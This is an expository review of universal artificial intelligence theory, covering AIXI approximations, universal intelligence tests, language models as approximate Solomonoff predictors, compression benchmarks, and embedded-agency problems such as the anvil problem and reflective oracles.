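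The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again, so the best reply is then paper. When the opponent is playing at random, all three moves have the same expected reward, but only scissors can lose to rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then switch to paper for one round. This happens once every four rounds on average, so the highest possible score is 0.25 per round. An agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to prefer scissors.

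The main experiments used 500 simulations per move during learning, on a computer with eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. At various points, the designers switched off exploration and recorded the average reward over 5,000 cycles. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but it needed so much computation that it could run only about 50,000 cycles in two days. MC-AIXI-CTW's computing time per cycle does not grow with experience, so it can run for millions of cycles.

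According to Kim and Lee, the agent can perform optimally in rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid if it has enough computing time. Optimal performance is 0.25 per round in rock-paper-scissors and at most 1/18 in Kuhn poker, where the opponent plays perfectly.

Pacman was the hardest test. The agent moves through a 17×17 maze, collecting food and avoiding four ghosts. It observes only nearby walls, anything in a direct line of sight, the smell of food and whether a power pill is active. Nobody knows the best possible score, so *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* uses the game mainly to show how the agent scales. With the settings used, the agent's model uses fewer than four past moves and it plans only four moves ahead, so it cannot remember the layout of the maze or plan a route to distant food.

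The experiments showed that a single agent built on AIXI's principles could learn nine different tasks without being told their rules. They are weaker evidence about AIXI itself, because the agent used a short-memory model instead of the universal mixture and did much of its exploring through random actions.

### Successors up to 2026

Like MC-AIXI-CTW, DeepMind's MuZero, published in its final form in 2020, combines a learned model with Monte Carlo tree search, but its model is a neural network. It reached top-level play in Go, chess and shogi. It has no mixture of hypotheses with Occam weights, so it resembles AIXI less than MC-AIXI-CTW does.

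Others kept the Bayesian mixture and looked for better inputs. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng (one of MC-AIXI-CTW's designers) had the agent describe a large world by the answers to logical yes-or-no questions. A selection step keeps the questions that help with prediction. They tested the agent on controlling an epidemic in a contact network, where a context of raw observations would have been far too long.

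Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI in 2026. It predicts returns by context tree weighting, so it needs no tree search. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid, running each experiment eight times. With the same computing time, AIQI did better on all three.

The comparison favours AIQI in some ways. MC-AIXI-CTW used 200 simulations per move in the two games. To keep running times manageable, Kim and Lee reduced this to 40 in the grid and stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 cycles in all three tasks, while AIQI ran for 100,000. AIQI therefore needs less computation per decision, but the experiment does not show that it learns more from each cycle. Researchers were still using these three toy tasks 17 years after the first version of the MC-AIXI paper.

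### Sampling environments to estimate the score

The universal intelligence measure is a sum over all computable environments, so it needs its own approximation. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an *anytime* test in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010). The examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

They changed the measure in several ways to make this possible. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a version of Levin's $Kt$, so that the environments respond in a reasonable time. They balanced the rewards so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. They excluded environments in which the agent's actions can stop affecting its rewards, since one early mistake would otherwise make the rest of the exercise useless. The test starts with simple environments and short response times, then becomes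 harder if the agent does well and easier if it does badly, so it can suit very different agents.

Legg and Joel Veness took a more direct route in 2011 with the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a very small programming language and used each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often, with a probability that falls exponentially with length, so the sampling itself supplies the weights. If $\hat V_i$ is the agent's average reward in the $i$-th sampled program, the estimated score is simply

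$$\widehat{\Upsilon}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_i$$

The test does not require computing $K$. It must cut off programs that take too long to respond, so it covers only environments that run quickly.

Legg and Veness compared an agent that acts at random, one that mostly repeats the action with the highest average reward, several forms of *Q-learning* and MC-AIXI. Q-learning keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action after each observation. The random agent scored about zero, MC-AIXI scored highest and the others were in between. Legg and Veness expected this order, which suggests that the test measures something sensible for simple agents. The result cannot show that the score matches intelligence in general, because they based their expectation on the same ideas about learning and planning that underlie the measure.

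Sampling error also limits the test. If an agent's scores, on a scale from −100 to 100, have a standard deviation of 50 across programs, then a sample of 10,000 programs determines its average to within about 1 point. But a particular 30-bit program comes up only about once in a billion draws, so a test of this size almost never includes any given complicated environment, and its result depends mostly on simple ones.

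### Twenty people and a table of numbers

*Comparing Humans and AI Agents*, a 2011 paper by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, used a version of the anytime test to compare twenty people with a Q-learning program. The people and the program took seven exercises. In each exercise, the participant moved between a few connected cells while two other characters, one good and one evil, left rewards and penalties behind them. The participants had to work out the pattern from experience.

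People and the Q-learner achieved similar average scores, with no significant difference between them. The program had only the information in its table, while the people could hold a conversation, cook a meal and learn a profession. A scale that gives them similar scores does not measure what people usually mean by intelligence.

The exercises may have been too simple and too short for most human abilities to matter, in which case harder environments might separate people from the algorithm. But the universal measure gives most of its weight to simple environments, so a sample faithful to it will have the same problem. Another explanation is that people rely on knowledge of objects, language and other people, which the abstract cells gave them little chance to use. The sample was small and the experiment tested only one algorithm, but it still shows that a test can closely follow a general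 definition of intelligence and fail to distinguish a person from a very limited program.

### Why developers use task benchmarks

Developers now measure AI systems mainly with *benchmarks*, fixed collections of tasks such as mathematics problems, software repairs or office work. A customer who needs software repaired learns more from a test of software repairs than from an average over random programs. Benchmarks also allow direct comparison with people, because experts can do the same tasks.

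Current language models start with a lot of knowledge about the human world. They can use almost none of it when the test is to exchange meaningless symbols with a random program. Someone interested only in learning from scratch might welcome this, but most users want to know what a model can do with everything it has learned.

A universal test of a large model also takes a lot of computation. Ten thousand sampled programs with 1,000 cycles each require ten million decisions. At one second per decision, the test would take 116 days if they ran one after another. A Q-learner can make the same number of decisions in minutes. Running many copies of a model in parallel would shorten the test but would not reduce the total computation.

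One advantage of sampled environments over published benchmarks is that a generator can produce new ones for every test, so developers cannot train on them in advance. Part of Chollet's ARC test is kept secret to get some of the same protection, but its puzzles are designed by people to need only basic knowledge that humans share. ARC therefore tests learning on unfamiliar tasks without giving most of the weight to the shortest programs.

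## Neural networks as approximate universal predictors

AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW search while they run, whereas a neural network does most of its computation during training and then a fixed amount for each prediction. Language models are trained to minimise log loss on text from a vast number of sources, and the best predictor for that objective is the Bayesian mixture of those sources. How closely such a network approximates Solomonoff's predictor therefore depends on the sources of its training data and on how close training gets to the optimum.

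### Why log loss leads to a mixture

Suppose every training sequence comes from a source $\nu$, drawn at random with probability $w_\nu$. A sequence $x$ then turns up with probability $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, which is the mixture of the sources. The expected log loss of a predictor $\rho$ on these data splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2\rho(x)\big]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

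The entropy $H(\xi)$ is the loss that no predictor can avoid, because the data are random. The relative entropy $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ between the two predictors over whole sequences is never negative, and it is zero only if $\rho$ gives every sequence the same probability as $\xi$. The mixture is therefore the unique optimum. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) drew this connection for networks trained on many tasks at once.

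A network could be trained on 3,200 four-bit sequences from the two sources at the start of the theory, "always 1" with weight 1/4 and a fair coin with weight 3/4. About 800 sequences would come from "always 1" and 2,400 from the coin. About 300 of the coin's sequences would begin with 111, and half of those would continue with another 1. Of the roughly 1,100 sequences that begin with 111, about 950 would therefore continue with a 1. That share is 19/22, the same answer Bayes' rule gave. The network can learn this prediction by matching the frequencies in the data, without being given the information that there are two sources.

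After training, the network's weights stay fixed, but its predictions still adapt as it reads more of a sequence. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, call this *amortised* Bayesian prediction, because the computation for inference is done once, during training, and every later prediction reuses the result. They explain *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, as the same process. On this view a prompt is data, so one can make a coin predictor expect heads 70 per cent of the time by showing it 70 heads and 30 tails.

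The argument applies only if the network can represent the mixture and training finds it, and only to sources within the training distribution. Within these limits, small experiments agree with it closely. Genewein and colleagues describe tests with LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and carry a running memory. LSTMs trained on coins of unknown bias matched the exact Bayesian predictions, and their internal states tracked the counts of heads and tails. In a harder version, where the coin's bias changed at unknown moments, their total loss over 256 flips was within about a hundredth of a unit of the exact algorithm's. The networks also learned the prior of their training data. A network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, just as the exact algorithm for the first pattern does.

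### Training on random programs

This argument yields Solomonoff's predictor only if the training distribution is universal. No computer can calculate $M$, but anyone can draw samples from it by feeding coin flips to a universal machine. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on data of this kind. They capped program length, running time and output length, because some random programs run forever. They proved that as these caps rise, a successfully trained network with enough capacity and data converges to the version of $M$ whose probabilities sum to one.

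Their universal machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move a pointer, change a number, loop or print. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They compared LSTMs, plain recurrent networks, recurrent networks with an added stack or tape for memory, and Transformers. Each came in three sizes, and the largest Transformer had only six layers. Every network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences.

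Separate networks were trained on two other kinds of data. The first came from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is exactly optimal. The largest Transformers and LSTMs matched its performance, and on individual sequences the Transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. The second was a mix of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, on which the largest Transformer did best by a clear margin.

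For the random programs, there is no exact answer to compare with. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead took the program that had printed each sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and used its length as an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. Every network had a loss below this limit without being given the program. But the limit is loose, since it counts only one of the programs that print each sequence. The data were also mostly simple, with irregular patterns in only about one output in 5,000.

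At most 64 million sequences passed through each network, so coverage is thin. A particular series of nine instructions has a probability of one in 40 million, so it would begin about one or two of the programs. A particular series of 20 would almost certainly never appear. For anything longer than a few instructions, the network must generalise from other programs, and the theorem about the optimum does not establish whether it will.

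Transformers trained only on random programs generalised a little, doing slightly better than chance on the 15 algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the suffix-tree data. Better sampling of programs might strengthen the effect. The prior stays universal even if the programs do not come from fair coin flips, so Grau-Moya and colleagues could favour instruction patterns that tend to produce interesting output. This raised the share of interesting sequences from 0.02 to 2.5 per cent, but they had not yet retrained the networks on these data when the paper appeared.

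The clearest failure came with longer sequences. All the networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024, the Transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after the 256th symbol, and their errors were often ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs did best of the networks, while context tree weighting works equally well at any length. Genewein and colleagues suspect the cause is the Transformers' positional encodings, which mark each symbol's place in the sequence, because training included no positions beyond 256. A network can therefore match the exact algorithm throughout its training range without having learned a procedure that works beyond it. This falls far short of Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers the whole infinite future of a sequence.

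### Compression, with and without the weights

Nobody can calculate the exact mixture behind the text on the internet, so researchers test large models indirectly, by how well they compress data. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2024) tested models that are now old, using the models' predictions to encode one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small images and recorded speech. The language models had trained only on text. The table below shows some of the results, which Genewein and colleagues reproduce, with compressed size as a percentage of original size. The last column also counts the space needed to store the model.

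| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, including the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG (images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
| FLAC (audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

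The largest model compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The small Transformer, which was also trained on text, more than doubled the size of both kinds of data. The large models learned something that carries over to data quite unlike their training text. The comparison somewhat favours them, because all the compressors worked on 2,048-byte pieces to suit the models, which limits how much repetition a program like gzip can exploit.

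A receiver needs the model to decode the message, and the largest model's weights take up 140 gigabytes. At the rates in the table, that model would have to compress about 350 gigabytes of text before the space it saved over gzip matched the size of its weights. It would have to compress about 1,500 gigabytes of speech to save that much over FLAC. For a fixed amount of data, there is therefore a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save.

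Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for that size. They trained Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or combinations of these, and tested them on one gigabyte of other data. Models with up to 20 million parameters could beat both general and specialised compressors, even when the weights counted towards the compressed size, but only on types of data they had trained on. Transfer to new types was generally weak. The broad transfer that Delétang and colleagues saw must therefore begin somewhere between 20 million and a billion parameters, or depend on the much more varied text that large models are trained on. Genewein and colleagues list this as an open question.

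Whether the weights should count depends on what the test is for. Someone sending a single file must count them, but they matter less if the model is a general tool that will process many terabytes. A sender and a receiver can also avoid transmitting the weights by sharing only the training code and training identical networks on the data as the message arrives. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, whose work the 2026 review cites, found that this gives much shorter total descriptions than sending finished weights.

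### A small gap in training, a large error on one source

A real network never reaches the optimum exactly. Li and Teng write $\eta$ for the remaining gap $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$, measured in bits over an entire sequence, and work out how much of the convergence theorem survives it. The ideal mixture has a total squared error of order $K$ on a source of complexity $K$. For a predictor with gap $\eta$, the error can be as large as order

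$$K+\eta\,2^{K}$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $K=20$, this is about 10,500, ignoring constants. But averaged over all sources, weighted by their priors, the predictor's error exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most $\eta\ln 2$, or about 0.007.

The construction behind the large error shows how both results hold for the same predictor. It uses a source that always prints one fixed sequence $z$, and a prefix $y$ of $z$ to which the mixture gives a probability $q$ of only about $2^{-20}$. The predictor copies the mixture's predictions everywhere except for the next $N$ steps along $z$ after $y$, where it gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each.

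The altered predictions barely affect the training loss. Only about one sequence in a million begins with $y$, and each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss, so the gap is at most $qN$. A gap of 0.01 therefore allows 10,485 altered predictions. Data from the source $z$ always begin with $y$, so every altered prediction applies to them. Each adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240. The source's weight is about one in a million, so this adds only 0.005 to the average.

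Li and Teng proved that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many sources, though not for every source. Their result is also about the worst predictor with a given gap, which training might rarely produce. But the errors in their construction fall on the sequences that networks are trained on least, so a model that scores well on a broad benchmark could plausibly do badly on a rare kind of problem.

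A gap of 0.01 bits is also very optimistic. If a language model's loss is a thousandth of a bit per token higher than the ideal mixture's, the gap over 100,000 tokens is 100 bits. The guarantee for a single rare source is then useless, but the average guarantee still limits the total excess error to about 69, or about 0.0007 per prediction.

Developers can protect a rare family of tasks by giving it more of the training data. If its share is $\lambda$, the excess error on that family, compared with a mixture built specially for it, is at most of order $\log_2(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$. With $\eta=0.01$ and a share of one in 100,000, this bound is about 1,017. Raising the share to 10 per cent lowers it to about 3.4, if training still reaches the same gap $\eta$. The same formula with $1-\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$ bounds the harm to all other tasks, which is about 0.16 at the 10 per cent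 share. Li and Teng take this as support for using synthetic data, and for mixing old data into later training so that a model does not forget what it learned.

Under their bounds, the choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for the ideal one. If two machines' measures of complexity differ by at most $c$ bits, choosing the wrong one adds at most about $c$ bits to the ideal predictor's error. For an approximate predictor, the limit on the average excess error grows to order $c+4^{c}\eta$. Even when the gap $\eta$ is only 0.01, a ten-bit difference allows an error of about 10,500.

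### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Young and Witbrock proposed in 2024 that Transformers could be modelled as bounded approximations to Solomonoff induction. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) made the stronger claim that training approximates the universal prior and that predicting the next token approximates Solomonoff's predictions.

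The argument uses programs built from a trained model. For any text $x$, the program contains a compressed version of $x$ that the model can decode, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed. The machine decodes $x$ and then uses the model and the seed to write a continuation. Adding up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all seeds gives $\overline{M}(x)$. Since these programs all print $x$, $\overline{M}(x)$ can never exceed $M(x)$. Lower log loss makes the compressed text shorter, which raises $\overline{M}(x)$. After rescaling, the predictions from $\overline{M}$ are roughly the same as the model's.

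This is correct, but it proves much less than the claim, because a lower bound can rise without coming close to the quantity it bounds. The construction would also work with any computable predictor, including one that treats every symbol as a fair coin flip. Wan and Mei also build the model's weights into the universal machine, so the length of the weights, up to about a trillion bits for a model with 70 billion parameters, is not counted. Sterkenburg's objection that any working method approximates Solomonoff's under some choice of machine applies fully here. The vantage-point theorem offers a fairer way to count, because it lets the universal predictor consult the training data too.

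Wan and Mei used the theory to suggest filling a prompt with the examples on which the model is least confident. This improved the classification of spam, emotions and news compared with choosing examples on which it was confident, especially for smaller models. The result is useful, but even without Solomonoff's theory one would expect a learner to gain more from examples it finds hard.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue the opposing case in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. The title refers to Claude Shannon's statistical theory of information. They argue that log loss rewards a model for matching its training distribution, and that nothing in this objective lists programs or weights them by $2^{-\text{length}}$. Filtering the data or repeating some of it changes the optimum, so part of the credit for a model's inductive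 ability belongs to whoever assembled the data. More computing power brings the model closer to the optimum but does not change it. They also consider compression a weak test, because a program like gzip does well on repetitive data without finding the process that produced it.

Zenil and colleagues and the review by Genewein and colleagues start from the same equation but disagree about whether human text comes close enough to a universal distribution. Zenil and colleagues do not dispute that a network could learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictor, and the review does not dispute that the optimum depends on the data. The review calls human text "highly biased but approximately universal", but nobody has measured whether it is.

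Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. They defined 177,591 simple programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, so that they could calculate a length-weighted mixture exactly. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts from the counts of past symbols like a single leaf in context tree weighting. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. On the sequence where each model did worst, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code after 24 symbols, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Guessing all three digits with equal probability loses only 38 bits over 24 symbols, and the worst models fell further behind than that because they were confident in wrong predictions.

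However, 3.32 bits is a poor test of the claim, because it follows from the chosen weight of 0.1, and Solomonoff's predictor has no such weight. Its shortfall against the counting code may be as large as the length of that code's shortest program, which in an ordinary language could easily be 100 bits. A better test is whether the shortfall stops growing. Over 256 symbols, it settled at between 7 and 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit, as it should for a mixture. For three others it kept growing, although more slowly than the sequence. This evidence is also uncertain, because the test discards any probability a model gives to anything except the three digits, which for one model was up to 83 per cent. The test discarded the most probability for the same models whose shortfall settled.

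In another test, the models gave some probability to continuations that none of the 177,591 programs would print. Solomonoff's predictor would do the same, because it also includes every other program. Zenil and colleagues also tested whether a model's size affects how closely its losses follow program length. As model size increased, one family of models moved towards the length-weighted mixture and another moved away. Putting a space after each digit changed these results. They conclude that they have not established an effect of size in either direction.

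In their smaller experiment, predictors saw 16 bits from a hidden rule and had to predict the next 64. A small Transformer trained only on those 16 bits was right 54 per cent of the time. A mixture over the rules that fitted the data was right 65 per cent of the time when it weighted them by program length and, unexpectedly, 75 per cent when it weighted them equally. Having the right rules among the hypotheses clearly helped, but preferring short ones did not. The Transformer's failure is weak evidence about language models, which can adapt because they were trained on enormous numbers of other sequences.

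The review also cites evidence against the more modest claim that language models are good Bayesians. Fabian Falck and colleagues found that leading models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian predictions must meet when the order of the data carries no information. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory describes only the optimum, so the violations show how far the models still are from it.

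It is reasonable to describe a language model as a rough approximation to a mixture over the processes that produce human text. The small experiments support this description, and it helps to explain in-context learning. The stronger claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction means little until someone shows that a model's loss on every simple source stays within a fixed amount of the best predictor's loss on that source. Zenil and colleagues suggest a suitable experiment, using sequences that a statistical method compresses equally well but that come from programs of very different lengths. A model close to Solomonoff's would learn the short programs much faster.

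### Adding a planner

*From AGI to ASI* turns AIXI's design into a recipe for building general agents, which is to learn the best universal predictor possible and then use it to plan. Chess gives some idea of how much planning adds. Genewein and colleagues report that the Leela Chess Zero network has a rating of 2292 when it plays its top-ranked move without search, and 2858 with 400 simulated continuations per move. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that lead is expected to score about 96 per cent of the available points.

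Training can also replace some of the planning. A Transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the evaluations that Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, gave to 530 million positions. It reached a rating of 2299 without search and solved 95 per cent of a set of new chess puzzles. Self-AIXI and AIQI are theoretical agents that take the same approach.

Prediction alone carries over to action less reliably. A model that imitates recorded behaviour may treat its own moves as evidence about the world, the error that Ortega's interventions prevent. The review also describes language models that could explain perfect play at tic-tac-toe but failed to play that way, and it calls such performance still brittle in early 2026. Current systems can nevertheless carry out some long tasks. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a case where AI rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language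 in under two weeks.

The recipe depends on learning because brute-force search gains little from faster computers. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that if the past decade's trends continue for another decade, the effective computing power available for AI will grow ten-billion-fold. With that increase, a search through all programs, like AIXItl's, could handle programs only 33 bits longer.

Modern AI did not develop mainly from universal AI. The networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues are a rare case in which the theory determined the training data, and even their largest Transformer had only six layers.

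## Agents that are part of the world they model

AIXI is separate from the world it acts in. It sends actions in and gets percepts back, and nothing in the environment can change how it chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them. Any machine people build will instead be *embedded*, because its processor will obey the same physics as everything around it. AIXI is also missing from its own hypotheses, because no program can approximate its behaviour from below.

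This causes problems when the world can damage the agent's hardware, when the agent meets another agent like itself, and when the agent is smaller than the world it has to model. A solution to one may not help with the others.

### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI are partly unfair when they describe a robot that drops an anvil on the computer running it because it gives no probability to being part of its environment. A program in AIXI's mixture can specify that dropping the anvil leads to a reward of 0 forever, or that the motors stop responding to commands afterwards. But no program can specify that the agent will make worse decisions afterwards, because every program takes the agent's actions as an input.

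Suppose a robot has 100 cycles left and knows which of its ten buttons gives a reward of 1 per cycle. It can first collect a bonus of 5 by letting a weight fall on its processor, after which it will press buttons at random. Refusing the bonus yields a total reward of 100, and accepting it yields about 15. AIXI's planning rule assumes that the robot will take the best available action in every later cycle, so a robot using it values accepting at 105 and takes the bonus. Later experience would not correct the error, since the buttons still give exactly the rewards that the robot's hypotheses predict.

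Cole Wyeth suggests a small extension in which an approximation of AIXI reviews its past actions and checks whether they were the ones its policy recommends. If its actions got worse after minor knocks, the agent could learn that the world affects how well its body follows its policy. Wyeth thinks pain evolved in humans as a patch for the same problem. The extension works only if the agent survives the early knocks it learns from.

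### Missing probability as death

The theory can represent an agent's death through the probability that goes missing when a program stops producing output. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted this missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They showed that it has the same effect as a chance of entering a state where every reward is 0 for ever.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards have weight 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action has value 1 and always choosing the risky action has value 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action.

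Subtracting 3 from both rewards would not change the choice of an agent that was certain to live forever. But for an agent that can die, playing safe is now worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, because death ends the losses. Martin and colleagues found that agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal for this reason.

They also proved that an agent's confidence in its survival grows the longer it lives. Each time the agent survives a cycle, a hypothesis that gave it a 50 per cent chance of death loses half its weight relative to a hypothesis with no danger. After 20 cycles its relative weight has fallen by a factor of about a million. This reasoning is sound for a danger the agent keeps facing, but a robot that has never dropped an anvil on itself learns little from its survival about whether doing so would kill it.

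### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may simply have no further predictions. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation of the history. The agent considers every way of distributing it and plans for the one with the lowest expected utility. This worst-case expected utility is a *Choquet integral*, which extends the ordinary average to non-additive probabilities.

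If 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, and the two readings give the same values. But in the example as stated, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, which raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3. The agent now prefers the risky action, which is a mistake if the interruption really is death.

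Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards with a utility for the whole history. Under the death reading, a designer must choose utilities for histories that end. For example, the designer could rank every history that ends within 1,000 cycles below every history that continues past that point. The utility must be *continuous*, meaning that events far enough in the future make an arbitrarily small difference to it. Otherwise there may be no best policy, as in the case of the immortal agent that never collects its prize.

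The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the utility from below, then a program can also approximate the best achievable value from below. The death reading generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst case. Neither reading gives the agent information about its own hardware, so the robot still has to learn which objects can break it.

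### Why rational players miss each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the opponent might use, weights them by Bayes' rule and plays the best reply to the mixture. That reply may not be on the other player's list. Adding it changes the other player's mixture and best reply, and the new reply may be missing from the first player's list. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that already contains the best replies to mixtures over that set.

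A solution would be valuable because, as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993, Bayesian players in a repeated game who give positive probability to each other's actual strategies come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. One of their examples is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players consider a list of strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or for ever, and answer any defection by defecting for ever. The best reply to such opponents is also on the list, so the list includes the strategies the players actually use. But it is tiny and works only for one known game, and later impossibility theorems suggested that a much richer list could not work.

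If two players are ordinary programs and each simulates the other to predict its move, they run into an infinite regress. The first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid the regress. They gave programs access to an imaginary device, called a *reflective oracle*, that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The programs it is asked about can flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

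The random answers remove the usual contradiction. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

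The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs for ever, the oracle treats its probability of outputting 1 as some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. It treats the probability of outputting 0 as the remainder, so the two sum to one.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between heads and tails as follows:

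1. **Find the opponent's probabilities.** Each question halves the range of possible values, so 20 questions determine a probability to within one millionth.
2. **Estimate the value of each action.** The agent uses these probabilities to calculate expected future reward, to any precision it likes.
3. **Compare the values.** The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(V_{\text{heads}}-V_{\text{tails}}+1)$ and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so it plays heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is optimal.

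This whole procedure is a program that uses the oracle, so the best reply belongs to the same class as the opponents' strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* proves that the class also contains a mixture that dominates every strategy in it, so players can use this mixture as their belief about each other. In repeated matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with roughly equal probability.

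Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. They also showed that players who use Thompson sampling learn to play well in any computable game, even if they don't know the game or, at first, that other players exist. Over time, the probability that a player's strategy is within a chosen margin of the best reply approaches one. According to the 2025 paper, which supplies the missing proof, the earlier work did not correctly state or prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players.

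All these results assume that the agents have unlimited computation and consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can treat ties and unfinished programs differently, so agents with different oracles might not make consistent predictions. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a shared oracle is hard to justify for humans in general, but suggests it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

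### Predicting actions and percepts together

Reflective oracles allow AIXI to model other agents, but its own actions can still be a separate input. The most direct way to put the agent inside its world is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent *joint AIXI*. Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

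Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on an environment where each percept copies the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI can learn this rule from any sequence of actions because the rule is one of its hypotheses. Joint AIXI must also predict the actions. For some incomputable sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by more than a fixed amount.

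The predictor fails to learn because of the missing probability. If it rescales its probabilities to sum to one, it learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. For example, it might give the correct percept a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, with 0.39 missing. Rescaling raises the correct percept's probability to 0.98. The predictor had already learned which percept would come next if the sequence continued, but it still assigned the missing probability to the sequence ending.

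The proof covers only the worst case. Joint AIXI might never choose the actions that cause the failure, so its behaviour in practice remains unknown. It is also unknown whether rescaling still works in environments that involve chance.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) avoids both the missing probability and the restriction to deterministic rules. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the copying rule for percepts and uses the predictor's probabilities for actions. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis belongs to the class that the predictor dominates. The two have equal losses on the actions, so if the rule takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor's total loss on the percepts is at most 20 bits plus a constant. A similar result holds for computable rules that give only a range for a probability. If such a rule correctly places the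 probability of a 1 between 0.6 and 0.8, the predictions approach that range with probability 1.

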